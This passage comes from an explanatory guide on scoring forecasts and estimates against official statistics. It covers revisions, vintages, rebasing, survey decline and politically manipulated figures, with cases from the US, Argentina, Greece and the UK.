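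If a programme could reach a quarter of the areas, the best model would find 83% of the poorest quarter, while choosing the areas that are darkest at night would find 45%. Results varied widely by region. When the researchers trained the model on eight provinces and tested it on the ninth, it found 94% of the poorest quarter in the Western Province but only 46% in the Northern Province. Holding back random areas for testing raised the score by about 4 percentage points compared with holding back whole divisions, probably because neighbouring areas resemble each other.

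The asset index is an imperfect measure of poverty. Algama and colleagues compared it with an official estimate of how many people consume less than the poverty line, across 331 larger divisions. The asset index identified only 17 of the 25 poorest divisions by consumption. The 83% therefore measures how well the map finds areas with few assets, and nobody has tested how well it finds areas with low consumption. The consumption figures are also uncertain, because statisticians modelled them from a survey and the same census. A programme that replaces poor housing might reasonably use the asset index, while one that hands out food should probably use consumption.

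In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a satellite model to predict wealth, on an index from 0 to 100, using about 70,000 surveyed neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. The model's R² was 0.75, about as high as any earlier model's. They then calculated a range for each neighbourhood that should contain the survey's figure 90% of the time. To do this, they checked how far the model's first ranges missed in neighbourhoods held back for the purpose, and adjusted all the ranges accordingly. Half of the ranges were at least 28.7 points wide. Around the average neighbourhood, a range that wide runs from homes with basic floors and few possessions to homes with televisions and refrigerators.

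These errors matter most when a programme has a cut-off. The researchers set a poverty line at 20 points and compared three ways of deciding whether a neighbourhood falls above or below it. Two of the three leave a neighbourhood undecided if its range crosses the line.

| Method | Poor neighbourhoods classed as not poor | Other neighbourhoods classed as poor | Neighbourhoods classified |
|---|---|---|---|
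| Model's best guess | 20% | 13% | 100% |
| Standard 95% ranges | 1% | 0% | 34% |
| Ranges adjusted for this cut-off | 5% | 5% | 69% |

The third method lets a programme use the map where it is clear and survey the remaining 31%. In simulations for 17 countries, the researchers extended it to allocate a fixed aid budget. The programme skipped neighbourhoods clearly above the line, paid those clearly below it and surveyed the rest. Eligible neighbourhoods received more on average than they would have if the programme had surveyed everyone or divided the money equally. The error limits hold only if the neighbourhoods used to set the ranges resemble those where the programme operates, so a programme that moves to a new region needs a fresh survey there.

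The simulations treat the survey's figure as the truth, although it comes from a limited number of households. The wide ranges therefore include the survey's random errors as well as the model's. If the survey's reliability were 0.90, the model's true R² would be 0.83 under the rule for random error, and survey error would account for 40% of the squared error in the test. Ranges for true wealth would then be roughly 22 points wide instead of 29. The survey team could measure the reliability by returning to some of the neighbourhoods, interviewing different households and comparing the two averages.

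## Scoring forecasts against statistics that are later revised

In the previous section, a new census reversed the ranking of two population models. Revisions to economic statistics can do the same every month, because statistics offices publish an early estimate within weeks and replace it as better information arrives. The version published on a given date is called a vintage. A forecast can therefore be scored against several vintages, and the evaluator has to decide which one to use.

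### Why honest figures change

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had cut 23,000 jobs in July. A month later, BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) revised this to a gain of 21,000, after businesses that had missed the first survey deadline sent in their replies and BLS recalculated its seasonal factors, which remove regular patterns such as Christmas hiring. The answer to a forecasting question about whether employment fell in July therefore changed from "yes" in August to "no" in September.

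Fuller counts arrive later still, and a benchmark revision corrects a survey-based statistic to match them, often a year or more after the first estimate. Statistics offices also change their methods and the base year of a series, which is the year whose prices and mix of industries they use as a reference. Political pressure on statistics offices is a separate problem with different remedies.

### How BLS corrects the payroll figures

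Each month BLS surveys about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which employ roughly 26% of the workers on US payrolls, according to BLS's *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark*. It publishes a first estimate and revises it in each of the next two months. The survey cannot include firms that have just opened, and firms that have closed rarely reply, so BLS adds a modelled figure for openings and closings (Congressional Research Service, 2025), which makes every national payroll figure partly the output of a model.

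Once a year, BLS replaces the survey's estimate for March with a near-complete count. Nearly all US employers have to file unemployment-insurance records with their state, including how many people they employ. These records cover about 97% of the jobs the survey is meant to measure, and BLS builds a count for the other 3% from railroad and census data (BLS, 2025). The benchmark revision is the new count minus the survey's estimate.

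BLS then adjusts the months between the two March counts by assuming that the error grew at a steady rate. A month k months after the earlier March receives k/12 of the revision. The revision for March 2024 was −598,000, so BLS lowered the unadjusted level for September 2023 by about 299,000 and growth in each month from April 2023 through March 2024 by about 50,000. For the nine months after the new March count, BLS applies the survey's monthly changes to the corrected level and updates its model of openings and closings.

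The figures usually quoted for the last three years are −598,000, −898,000 and −79,000, but they are not on the same basis. The first two are final and the third is preliminary, and only the second is seasonally adjusted.

| Year to March | Preliminary, unadjusted | Final, unadjusted | Final, seasonally adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | −589,000 |
| 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 | −898,000 |
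| 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 | Due February 2027 |

The final 2025 figures come from the January issue of BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026), and the 2026 figure from BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026). BLS has not yet applied the −79,000 to its published series, so data downloaded now still show the uncorrected level for March 2026.

Even the largest of these revisions is small as a share of all jobs. The −862,000 revision was 0.5% of total employment, so a forecast of the total would score almost the same before and after it. Growth is a small difference between two large totals, so revisions change it much more in percentage terms. When BLS published the 2025 correction, its estimate of job growth during 2025 fell from 584,000 to 181,000, or 69%. The estimate for January 2025 went from a gain of 111,000 to a loss of 48,000.

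### How a revision reverses a ranking

Suppose one system forecasts average monthly job growth of 20,000 for the year to March 2026, and another forecasts 10,000. The corrected employment level for March 2025 was 157,540,000, and BLS later published 157,751,000 for March 2026, a gain of 211,000, or about 17,600 a month. Subtracting the preliminary revision of 79,000 leaves 132,000, or 11,000 a month. Reuters (2026) puts the seasonally adjusted monthly average before any revision at about 23,000.

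| Average monthly growth used as the answer | Error of the 20,000 forecast | Error of the 10,000 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 17,600 (unadjusted, before revision) | 2,400 | 7,600 |
| 11,000 (unadjusted, after preliminary revision) | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 23,000 (seasonally adjusted, before revision) | 3,000 | 13,000 |

The forecast of 20,000 scores better than its rival against the first and third figures but worse against the second, so an evaluator who did not specify seasonal adjustment in advance could choose a figure that favors either forecast.

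The win for the forecast of 10,000 is far from secure, because the final revision could change the result again. The two forecasts tie at 15,000 a month, which corresponds to a revision of −31,000. To reach that point, the final figure would have to be at least 48,000 higher than the preliminary one. In BLS's table of past revisions, the final figure was higher than the preliminary one in nine of the ten years from 2016 to 2025, and by more than 48,000 in six of them.

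Experts could not predict this revision well either. Writing the day before the release in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, Berger (2026) expected a small upward revision because insurance records for the first three quarters of the year showed that the survey had undercounted jobs. The median forecast of 20 economists was an upward revision of 183,000, according to the news report *美国非农就业初步下修7.9万人* (李, 2026). That revision would have put growth at nearly 33,000 a month and clearly favored the forecast of 20,000.

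### Past revisions as a measure of label error

An evaluator who has only the first figure can use earlier revisions to estimate how wrong it may be. From 2016 to 2025, the final benchmark revisions averaged about 300,000, ignoring direction. Spread over 12 months, that is about 25,000 a month, two and a half times the gap between the two forecasts.

A simple test is to apply each past revision to the first figure and see which forecast is closer to the result. If the first figure shows growth of 211,000 over the year, the revisions of 2017, 2018, 2021 and 2022 would favor a forecast of 20,000 a month, and the other six would favor a forecast of 10,000. The evaluator should therefore report that the first figure can't show which forecast is more accurate. If the forecasts were 20,000 and 150,000 a month, the lower one would be closer after every revision. Only the 2022 revision (+506,000)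 would come close to changing that, by raising growth to about 60,000 a month.

Ten revisions are a small sample and may not represent the next one. Eight were negative, and the average of all ten was −172,000, but an evaluator who adjusted every first figure by that average would have overcorrected for 2026 if the preliminary estimate is about right. BLS also changed its model of openings and closings in February 2026, so earlier errors may be a poor guide to later ones.

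Labels tend to be less accurate for states and industries than for the whole economy. The preliminary revision for March 2026 was −0.1% for the whole economy, but −1.4% for wholesale trade, +2% for transportation and warehousing, and +3% for the information industry. Across states, the preliminary revisions ranged from −1.2% to +1.0% and averaged 0.4% in absolute value, according to BLS. An evaluator who tests a system on states or industries needs the error for those series, because errors in individual series can cancel out in the national total.

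The benchmark doesn't remove the survey's random errors in individual months, which stay in the series permanently because the insurance count replaces only the March level and BLS spreads the correction evenly. BLS puts the standard error of a one-month change at about 74,000 jobs.

Suppose one system forecasts the true change exactly every month and another is always 50,000 too high. If the label errors in different months are unrelated, the better system's lead in squared error averages 50² a month, and label error makes that lead vary with a standard deviation of 2 × 50 × 74 (all in thousands). The lead would take about 35 months to reach twice its standard error, or more than 70 years if the second system were only 10,000 too high. A ranking based on a year of payroll forecasts therefore mostly reflects luck unless the systems differ a great deal.

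### Are the insurance records the truth?

A revision measures the gap between two sources, and both can be wrong. BLS describes its benchmark revision as the difference between two independently derived counts, each with its own errors. *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) attributes the preliminary revision of −911,000 jobs mainly to response error, where firms reported different numbers to the survey and the unemployment insurance system, and to nonresponse error, where firms that didn't answer the survey differed from those that did.

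Berger takes differences between what firms report to the survey and to the state as a reason to doubt that the insurance records are correct. If a firm tells the survey that it has 50 workers and the state that it has 45, the records alone don't show which number is right. The insurance count is still the better label for most purposes because it is nearly complete, which removes sampling error and nonresponse. But jobs that employers hide from both sources, such as cash-in-hand work, never cause a revision.

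### Rules for a forecasting test

The evaluator can prevent most disputes by following four steps:

1. Before collecting any forecasts, write down the exact series, whether it is seasonally adjusted, the period, and the vintage that will count as the answer.
2. Score every forecast against the first release and again against a later release, chosen in advance.
3. Use past revisions between those two releases to estimate the label error, and report whether the gap between systems is larger than it.
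4. In a back-test, which asks a system to "forecast" a past period, give the system only the vintages that existed on the forecast date.

The later release used for scoring should come equally long after each period. Using the latest available figures mixes vintages. In a file downloaded in December 2026, for example, the figures up to March 2025 match the insurance records, but those for later months do not. A system could appear to get worse or better over time only because its recent forecasts are scored against less accurate figures.

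The rules should also cover missing data. BLS did not collect household survey data for October 2025 because of a government shutdown, so a question about that month's unemployment rate has no answer. An evaluator who decides how to handle such questions only after seeing the forecasts can unintentionally favour one system.

Step 4 is the one developers most often get wrong without noticing. Suppose a developer tests a system's forecast for February 2025 and supplies payroll data through January. The current file shows a loss of 48,000 jobs for January 2025, but BLS published that figure only in February 2026. The system would be using a loss for a month that looked like a solid gain at the time, and its score would overstate how well it would have done with the data then available. Seasonal adjustment also leaks information, because BLS recalculates five years of factors at each benchmark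 using data from later months.

The remedy is to use archived vintages. ALFRED, an archive kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, returns many US series as they stood on a chosen date. If no archive exists, the developer can rebuild vintages from old press releases, or start saving each release now and test the system only on later periods.

### Which vintage suits which purpose

| Purpose of the system | Score it against |
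|---|---|
| Predicting an announcement or the market's reaction to it | The first release |
| Judging the state of the economy for policy or planning | The figure after the benchmark revision |
| Improving on the official early estimate | The figure after the benchmark revision, with the first release entered as a rival |
| Comparing forecasts over many years | Releases of the same age for every period |

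The third row matters for systems that estimate employment from faster data, such as payroll companies' records. If such a system had estimated that the US added 300,000 jobs in 2025, it would have looked poor against the earlier official figure of 584,000, with an error of 284,000. Against the revised figure of 181,000, its error would be 119,000, compared with 403,000 for the earlier official figure.

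Tests of language models usually score forecasts against the first release because it arrives soon, on a known date, and later revisions don't change the result. A test that waited for the final benchmark of March 2026 would produce no result until February 2027, by which time developers may have replaced the models.

However, scoring against the first release measures something narrower. Suppose one model gives a 70% chance that US employment fell in July 2026 and another gives 30%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and what happened, so lower is better. The models score 0.09 and 0.49 on the first release, which showed a fall. The scores swap on the second release, which did not show a fall. With a standard error of 74,000, a reported fall of 23,000 is also compatible with a true rise. If every true value was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of a true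 rise was about 38%.

Unlike predictable errors, random errors in early figures cancel out over many questions, so the better forecaster still tends to score better. A model that had learned that early payroll figures tend to run high would do best on a first-release test by forecasting a high figure, even if it expected BLS to revise the number down later. The question should therefore name the release used for scoring. If it asks only "how many jobs did the US add?", a model that gives its honest estimate of the final figure loses points because the question is ambiguous.

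Language models also make back-tests harder. A model may have read news stories about a revision during training, so supplying only old vintages in the prompt may not hide the revised numbers from it. A web search during the test can also return a page the agency has since updated. The safest questions are about releases that come out after both the model's training data and the forecast.

### When the level of GDP jumps

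Payroll revisions barely change the level of employment but can greatly change its growth rate. Changing the base year for GDP usually has a large effect on the level and little effect on the growth rate. A statistics office estimates GDP by weighting each industry by its size in the base year and relies on business surveys from around that time. If the base year is old, industries that have grown since then count for too little, and some are missing altogether.

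In November 2010, Ghana's statistics office moved its base year from 1993 to 2006 and announced that GDP was more than 60% larger than it had previously estimated. Nigeria moved its base year from 1990 to 2010 in April 2014, and its estimate of GDP for 2013 rose by 89%. The estimates rose because the new figures included activity, such as mobile telephone services, that the old ones had largely missed.

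Suppose a satellite model estimates a country's GDP at 150 when the official figure is 100, and rebasing then raises the official figure to 160. The model's error goes from +50% to −6%. Evaluators who had rejected the model based on the first result would have been wrong, and a model trained to reproduce the old figure would now be 38% too low. The two official series can still show similar growth, because an error of the same percentage in both years cancels when one is divided by the other. The error cancels only partly if the newly counted industries grow faster or slower than the rest.

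Revisions to GDP also change ratios that use it. Government debt worth 40% of GDP becomes 25% when a revision raises GDP by 60%, so a system that predicts which countries will exceed a debt limit can gain or lose correct answers without any change in borrowing.

The worst mistake is to join the old and new GDP series without adjustment. If real growth was 8% in the year the series changed, and the new base raised measured GDP by 60%, the combined data would show growth of 73%. A single false jump of this size can dominate the average error across dozens of countries. Before using a GDP series for scoring, the evaluator should check whether the statistics office recalculated earlier years on the new base. If it did not, the evaluator should score the periods before and after the change separately.

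### When waiting does not help

Low survey response can also make official statistics less reliable, as happened with the UK's Labour Force Survey, run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The share of sampled households taking part fell from nearly half in 2013 to about 17% in the third quarter of 2023. The ONS suspended the survey's usual estimates that October and brought them back in February 2024 with a warning about their quality. It has since raised the response rate and the sample size, but McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026), in *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, ask how the decline and recovery have affected the estimates.

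The recovery is a problem for forecasting tests because a change in who responds can look like a change in the economy. If a survey starts reaching employed people it used to miss, measured employment rises even when nobody has found a job. For the three months to August 2026, the survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while payroll tax records showed 92,000 fewer. The ONS said improvements to the survey had probably raised its estimates of employment growth temporarily, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026).

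A system that forecast growth of 150,000 would score better than one that forecast a fall of 50,000 when judged against the survey figure, but worse when judged against the payroll figure. The sources define employees differently, which could explain a steady gap between their totals, but is less likely to explain why their changes over a single year differ by 406,000.

UK labour market measures have continued to conflict. Curtis (2026), a member of parliament, notes in the post *We don't know how many people are unemployed* that the official unemployment rate fell to 4.6% in the November figures, while benefit claims rose and payroll records showed 32,000 fewer employees. These measure different things, so they need not match, and Curtis adds that in other months the pattern was reversed. In September 2026, half of the economists who answered the CfM-NIESR survey *The Quality and Usefulness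 of ONS Statistics* had low or very low confidence in UK labour market statistics, though only 18 answered.

ONS researchers have linked the survey to payroll tax records to test whether the records could correct for differences in who responds. They describe the work as early-stage, and ONS labels the results as not official statistics. Unlike in the US, there is therefore no scheduled date when a fuller count will correct the survey's employment figures. If ONS adopts the method, it may revise several years of estimates at once, which would change past test scores.

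For now, McKeown and Ayoubkhani recommend using administrative data to assess changes in employment. An evaluator who scores forecasts of UK employee numbers should do so, and also report the survey result. The payroll records exclude the self-employed and do not measure unemployment, so the survey is still the main source for both. Forecasts of the UK unemployment rate made between 2023 and 2026 are weak evidence of a system's skill unless the differences between systems are large.

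## Testing systems on politically shaped statistics

The UK survey became less reliable because fewer people answered it, and nobody gained from the errors. But a government can gain from official figures that show lower inflation or faster growth than its statisticians have measured. If it gets the figures it wants, the errors all lean in one direction and, unlike the random errors in early payroll figures, do not cancel out over many periods.

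These errors also tend to grow when the stakes are high, as in a recession or before an election. They can spread from one official series to another. Statisticians use price indexes to calculate real growth and poverty, for example, so two official sources may agree only because they share the same error. A system trained on the distorted series will probably learn the distortion and score well by repeating it, much as the shared-miss system did with the registry.

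### Four kinds of political influence

Accusations of political interference can refer to four quite different situations.

| Situation | What happens | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| False figures | The office publishes numbers that its own data do not support | Find an outside measure or drop the period |
| Chosen definitions | The office follows its stated method, but someone picked or kept that method for its result | Name the definition in the target and rescore under another reasonable one |
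| Suppressed or delayed releases | The office withholds an unwelcome number or publishes it late | Treat the gap as biased, since the missing periods are probably the worst ones |
| Pressure alone | Politicians threaten or dismiss officials, but nobody has shown that the figures changed | Keep using the figures and watch for a break |

The definition of Argentina's current consumer price index is disputed. Its weights, which determine how much each product counts, come from a 2004–05 survey of household spending. According to González-Rozada, an economist at Torcuato Di Tella University, the government indefinitely postponed a switch to 2017–18 weights in January 2026, after the head of the statistics office resigned. The International Monetary Fund had asked for the update in 2024.

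Suppose services have grown from 25% to 35% of household spending, and in one year the price of services rises by 60% and other prices by 20%. Inflation is 30% with the old weights and 34% with the new ones, although every recorded price is correct. Old weights can also overstate inflation if services become relatively cheaper, so a delay in updating them does not by itself prove a political motive.

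*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, cites the execution of the officials who ran the Soviet Union's 1937 census, whose findings displeased the government. Milder suppression can still ruin a test. If an office publishes nine monthly inflation figures of 1% and withholds three of 4%, a system that always forecasts 1% gets the same perfect score as one that forecast all twelve months correctly. The evaluator can't tell that the first system missed every spike.

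### Argentina's consumer prices

Argentina's annual inflation exceeded 12% in 2006. In January 2007, the government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, tested the official figures that followed. From October 2007 to March 2011, software recorded the daily price of every product on the websites of large supermarkets in Argentina and four other Latin American countries. Cavallo averaged the price changes in each product category and combined the categories using the official weights, so that the result could be compared with the part of the official index that covers the same food, drinks and household goods.

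| Country | Average annual inflation, online | Average annual inflation, official |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

The averages in Brazil and Colombia also nearly matched. These four countries act as a control group, because if the websites were unrepresentative, the method would probably have failed there too. In Argentina, online prices more than doubled over the period while the official index rose 35%.

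Cavallo checked several innocent explanations for the gap. A second supermarket, which sold only online and targeted richer customers, also had much higher inflation than the official rate. So did the 597 products that were under government price controls at some point. The simplest check used the basket of 45 foods that INDEC uses to define extreme poverty. The basket's cost rose by 91% online and by 31% in the official data. The online cost also jumped in March 2008, when striking farmers blocked roads and food ran short, but the official cost barely moved.

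The online data cover only goods, which make up just under half of Argentina's index, so 20% is not an estimate of overall inflation. The official weights are a smaller concern, because indexes without weights gave similar results. Cavallo and Rigobon (2016) add in *The Billion Prices Project* that some provincial governments, local economists and surveys of households' inflation expectations also pointed to rates of about 20%. Expectations are weak evidence of actual prices, but the provinces collected their own price data.

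The official figures still rose and fell at the right times. Both series showed inflation falling in 2009, and their monthly rates were more closely correlated in Argentina than in any of the other countries. Cavallo could nearly reproduce the official index by taking a third of online inflation each day, although the two averages in the table imply a ratio closer to two-fifths. This suggests that someone altered the final total and not the individual prices, but Cavallo has no direct evidence of how it happened.

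An evaluator could therefore use the official series to score forecasts of whether inflation would rise or fall, but not forecasts of its level. A correlation score would not reveal the problem at all, as with the satellite estimates of Ugandan yields that were consistently too high.

The false price index also affected other statistics. Using online food prices, Cavallo estimates a poverty rate of 25.9%, compared with the official 9.9%. Official real GDP growth for the year to March 2011 was about 10%, but adjusting for inflation with online prices reduces it to 0.5%, which Cavallo treats as a lower bound. If growth was actually 3%, a satellite model that estimated it correctly would have appeared to be wrong by about 7 percentage points when tested against the official figure.

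Outside sources also came under pressure. In February 2011, the government sent several economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened prison if they kept publishing their own inflation estimates. Seven provinces later announced that they would stop publishing theirs. An evaluator who counted the sources that disagreed with INDEC would have found fewer of them, even though the official figures were as wrong as before. Cavallo could continue because the software collected the prices from outside Argentina.

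The IMF did not find Argentina in breach of its reporting duties until July 2011, four years after the intervention. The IMF (2013) then censured the country over its price and GDP data. The manipulation ended when a new government took office in December 2015, and the IMF (2016) lifted the censure once it judged that both sets of data met international standards.

INDEC stopped publishing a national price index while it built a new one, and referred users to the indexes of the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis. MercoPress (2016) reported inflation for the month of December 2015 of 3.9% in the city and about twice that in San Luis, so honest sources can disagree widely over a short period. To build a long series, Cavallo and Bertolotto (2016) joined the official index up to 2007 to an online index from then on. A back-test that covers those years needs a similar substitute.

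### Greece's deficit figures

EU governments report their budget deficits to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and EU rules generally limit deficits to 3% of GDP. In spring 2009, Greece reported a deficit of 5.0% of GDP for 2008 and forecast 3.7% for 2009. After an election that October, the new government raised these figures to 7.7% and 12.5%. In a January 2010 report, the European Commission blamed poor methods, badly coordinated institutions and exposure to political pressure. By November 2010, the figure for 2009 had reached 15.4%, and Eurostat withdrew its reservations about the Greek data.

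The rise in Greece's 2009 deficit figure from 3.7% to 15.4% of GDP is a poor measure of false reporting, because the first figure was a forecast and the economy worsened during the year. The revision to the 2008 deficit is better evidence, since that year was already over when Greece reported 5.0%, but some of the revision came from poor methods.

Eurostat had accepted and published the 5.0%. An international body that republishes a country's figure is an independent source only if it has checked the accounts behind it. The correction also brought political pressure. Greek prosecutors pursued the head of the new statistics authority for allegedly inflating the deficit, while Eurostat defended the corrected figures.

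### Reported growth and night-time lights

Online prices and budget audits test one country at a time. Martinez (2022), summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, used satellite measurements of night-time light to look for exaggerated economic growth in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. Light rises with economic activity, and a government can't easily fake it.

Martinez tested whether the elasticity of reported GDP to light varies with a country's score on an index of political freedom. This elasticity is the percentage change in reported GDP that goes with a 1% change in light. Suppose that when light grows by 10%, democracies report GDP growth of 3% and autocracies report 4.05%. If the same growth in light reflects the same real growth in both, the autocracies have overstated their growth by 35%. The growth figures in this example are invented, but 35% is Martinez's estimate. On average,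 an autocracy that grows by 2% would report 2.7%.

The difference remained after Martinez allowed for many other country characteristics, including economic structure and level of development. It was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker checks, a pattern that differences in lighting alone would not easily explain.

Martinez's main assumption is that light and real growth are related in the same way under every kind of government. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) gives reason for caution. It finds that the elasticity between light and growth depends on the size of the areas compared, whether they are cities, the period and the satellite. The paper is about using lights to measure local growth and does not address Martinez's work.

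Night-time light is also much better at showing which places are richer than at showing which are growing. In three studies of the US and China, elasticities were 10 to 28 times larger when researchers compared different places than when they followed the same places over time. In a well-known study of 188 countries, light seemed to explain 77% of the variation in GDP over time. Gibson and colleagues found that this fell to 21% after they removed changes common to all countries.

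If growth in autocracies comes more from activities that emit little light, their reported GDP would rise faster than their light even if the figures were accurate. Given the evidence on incentives, this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the 35% estimate is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

Martinez's method measures how much autocracies overstate growth relative to democracies, but democracies may overstate it too. Chan and co-authors used night-time lights to study democracies and found that overstated growth tended to come before a rise in support for the government. An overstatement of about 1% was associated with a gain of 0.5% in voting intentions. If democracies overstated growth by 5%, Martinez's 35% estimate for autocracies would rise to about 42% (1.35 × 1.05 ≈ 1.42).

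The average overstatement across autocracies is also a poor guide to any single country. Dividing every autocracy's reported growth by 1.35 would make the accurate figures too low and leave the most inflated ones too high. Evaluators can use Martinez's result to decide which countries' figures to check, but they cannot get corrected labels from it.

### Pressure on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

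In August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), after the agency reported weak job growth for July and large downward revisions for the previous two months. Trump accused her of manipulating the figures but offered no evidence (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Economists and former BLS officials widely rejected the accusation (Axios, 2026, *Trump taps BLS economist to lead the data agency*). Brett Matsumoto, whom Trump later nominated for the job, also said he did not believe the data were fabricated (Miami Herald, *Trump nominee to head Bureau of Labor Statistics*).

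The dismissal is a clear case of pressure, but nobody has shown that the figures were false before or after it. Mutikani notes that the agency later reported job losses in some months, a jump in inflation and, in August 2026, the largest downward revisions since those that preceded the dismissal. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an agency can publish bad news and still slightly understate how bad it is.

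The benchmark revision, which compares the payroll survey with insurance filings, is a better test. If officials had inflated the payroll figures after August 2025, the filings for March 2026 should have shown far fewer jobs than the survey. The preliminary gap was less than a tenth of the previous year's, which predated the dismissal. But BLS compiles the filings itself, the final revision could differ, and the comparison does not test the inflation statistics.

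Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report, to lead the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but withdrew the nomination in September 2025. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. Matsumoto had worked at the agency since 2015 and became commissioner on 11 August, according to its *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner* (2026). At the confirmation hearing, Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods and that the agency would announce it in advance, with supporting research. Evaluators can check whether the agency keeps this promise, and an unexplained change in method would be a warning sign.

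The agency's shortage of staff and money is better documented than any political distortion. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. In 2025 it cut the number of prices it collects for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. These cuts probably make price figures noisier without biasing them in the government's favor.

The administration also plans to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told Mutikani that removing them from statistical staff would undermine trust. For now, an evaluator can keep using BLS figures, record August 2025 as a possible break, and repeat the comparison with the insurance filings each year.

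### Checking a series before using it

Before using a series that a government may have influenced, the evaluator should list the dates when someone gained a reason or the power to change it, such as an election, a new head of the statistics office, or the issue of bonds whose payments depend on inflation. The evaluator should then compare the series with a related one before and after each date. In Argentina, the consumer price index and the GDP deflator, which measures prices across the whole economy, moved closely together from 1994 to 2006, but from 2007 the deflator rose much faster. Both are official figures, so this break shows that something changed but not which figure was right. The deflator was also well below the online index.

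Next, the evaluator compares the official figures with sources that the office does not control, such as online prices, trading partners' customs records or satellite images. These sources also contain errors, so the evaluator needs to know how large a gap is normal. Inflation measured from online prices differed from the official rate by about 0.2 percentage points in Chile and 2 in Venezuela, but by nearly 12 in Argentina. The third-variable check used for the Ugandan harvests is less useful here because it also relies on correlations.

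The evaluator must also check whether anyone calibrated the outside source on official figures. Satellites measure brightness, and converting brightness into an estimate of economic activity requires economic data. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) reports that local differences in light closely track differences in economic activity in Italy and the US, but that light predicts the level of activity only after researchers set the conversion using local GDP or income data.

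*ReGNL* (2022) describes a model that predicts GDP from night-time lights and geographical coordinates, and suggests using such estimates to check whether governments inflate their GDP. This works only if the training data leave out the suspect figures. Otherwise, the model could use the coordinates to identify the country and reproduce its exaggeration. In the earlier example, a model fitted to the autocracies' own reports would predict growth of 4.05% when light grows by 10%, so the check would not detect the false figure.

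Ranking places avoids the conversion. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) ranks Chinese cities once by reported GDP and once by light. A city that is 40th by GDP but 90th by light deserves a closer look. However, if every city exaggerates by the same percentage, the ranks do not change. The study's alternative benchmark has the same weakness because it uses national GDP, also an official figure.

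### When the two sources conflict

Suppose official inflation for a year is 10%, while estimates from online prices and a provincial office are both about 24%. Before the national statistics office's director was replaced, the official and outside figures never differed by more than 1 percentage point. Model A, trained on the official series, forecast 11%. Model B, trained on shop prices, forecast 22%.

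| | Forecast | Error against the official 10% | Error against the independent 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 11% | 1 point | 13 points |
| Model B | 22% | 12 points | 2 points |

Each model wins by 11 points under one of the two sources. Averaging the sources would give 17%, a figure neither source supports, and model B would win by 1 point. The figure at which the models tie, 16.5%, is more useful. Model B is better unless the independent estimates are at least 7.5 points too high, and an error that large would be surprising given the earlier gap of 1 point.

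The evaluator should still report both scores but, by default, leave the year out of the overall ranking, because someone who chooses the true figure after seeing the scores can determine which system ranks first. Including the year is reasonable if the evidence is as strong as it was for Argentina and the evaluator chose the independent series before scoring.

Leaving the year out has a drawback. Suppose the test covers four other years in which the sources agree, and model A is wrong by 1 point in each and model B by 2.

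| How the disputed year is scored | Model A's average error | Model B's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Against the official figure | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Against the independent estimate | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Left out | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Model A scores better if the disputed year is left out, but that result covers only years when the official figures were sound. Disputed years are often those with the highest inflation, so the remaining test may not show how either model performs in a crisis. The evaluator should state which periods were dropped and what was happening in them.

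Dropping a year from the test also does not remove it from model A's training data. If the office becomes honest the next year and reports inflation of 25%, model A may still predict a rate near 10%. The first few years after an office regains its credibility are therefore a good test of whether a system has learned the old distortion, provided that its developer did not train it on data from those years.
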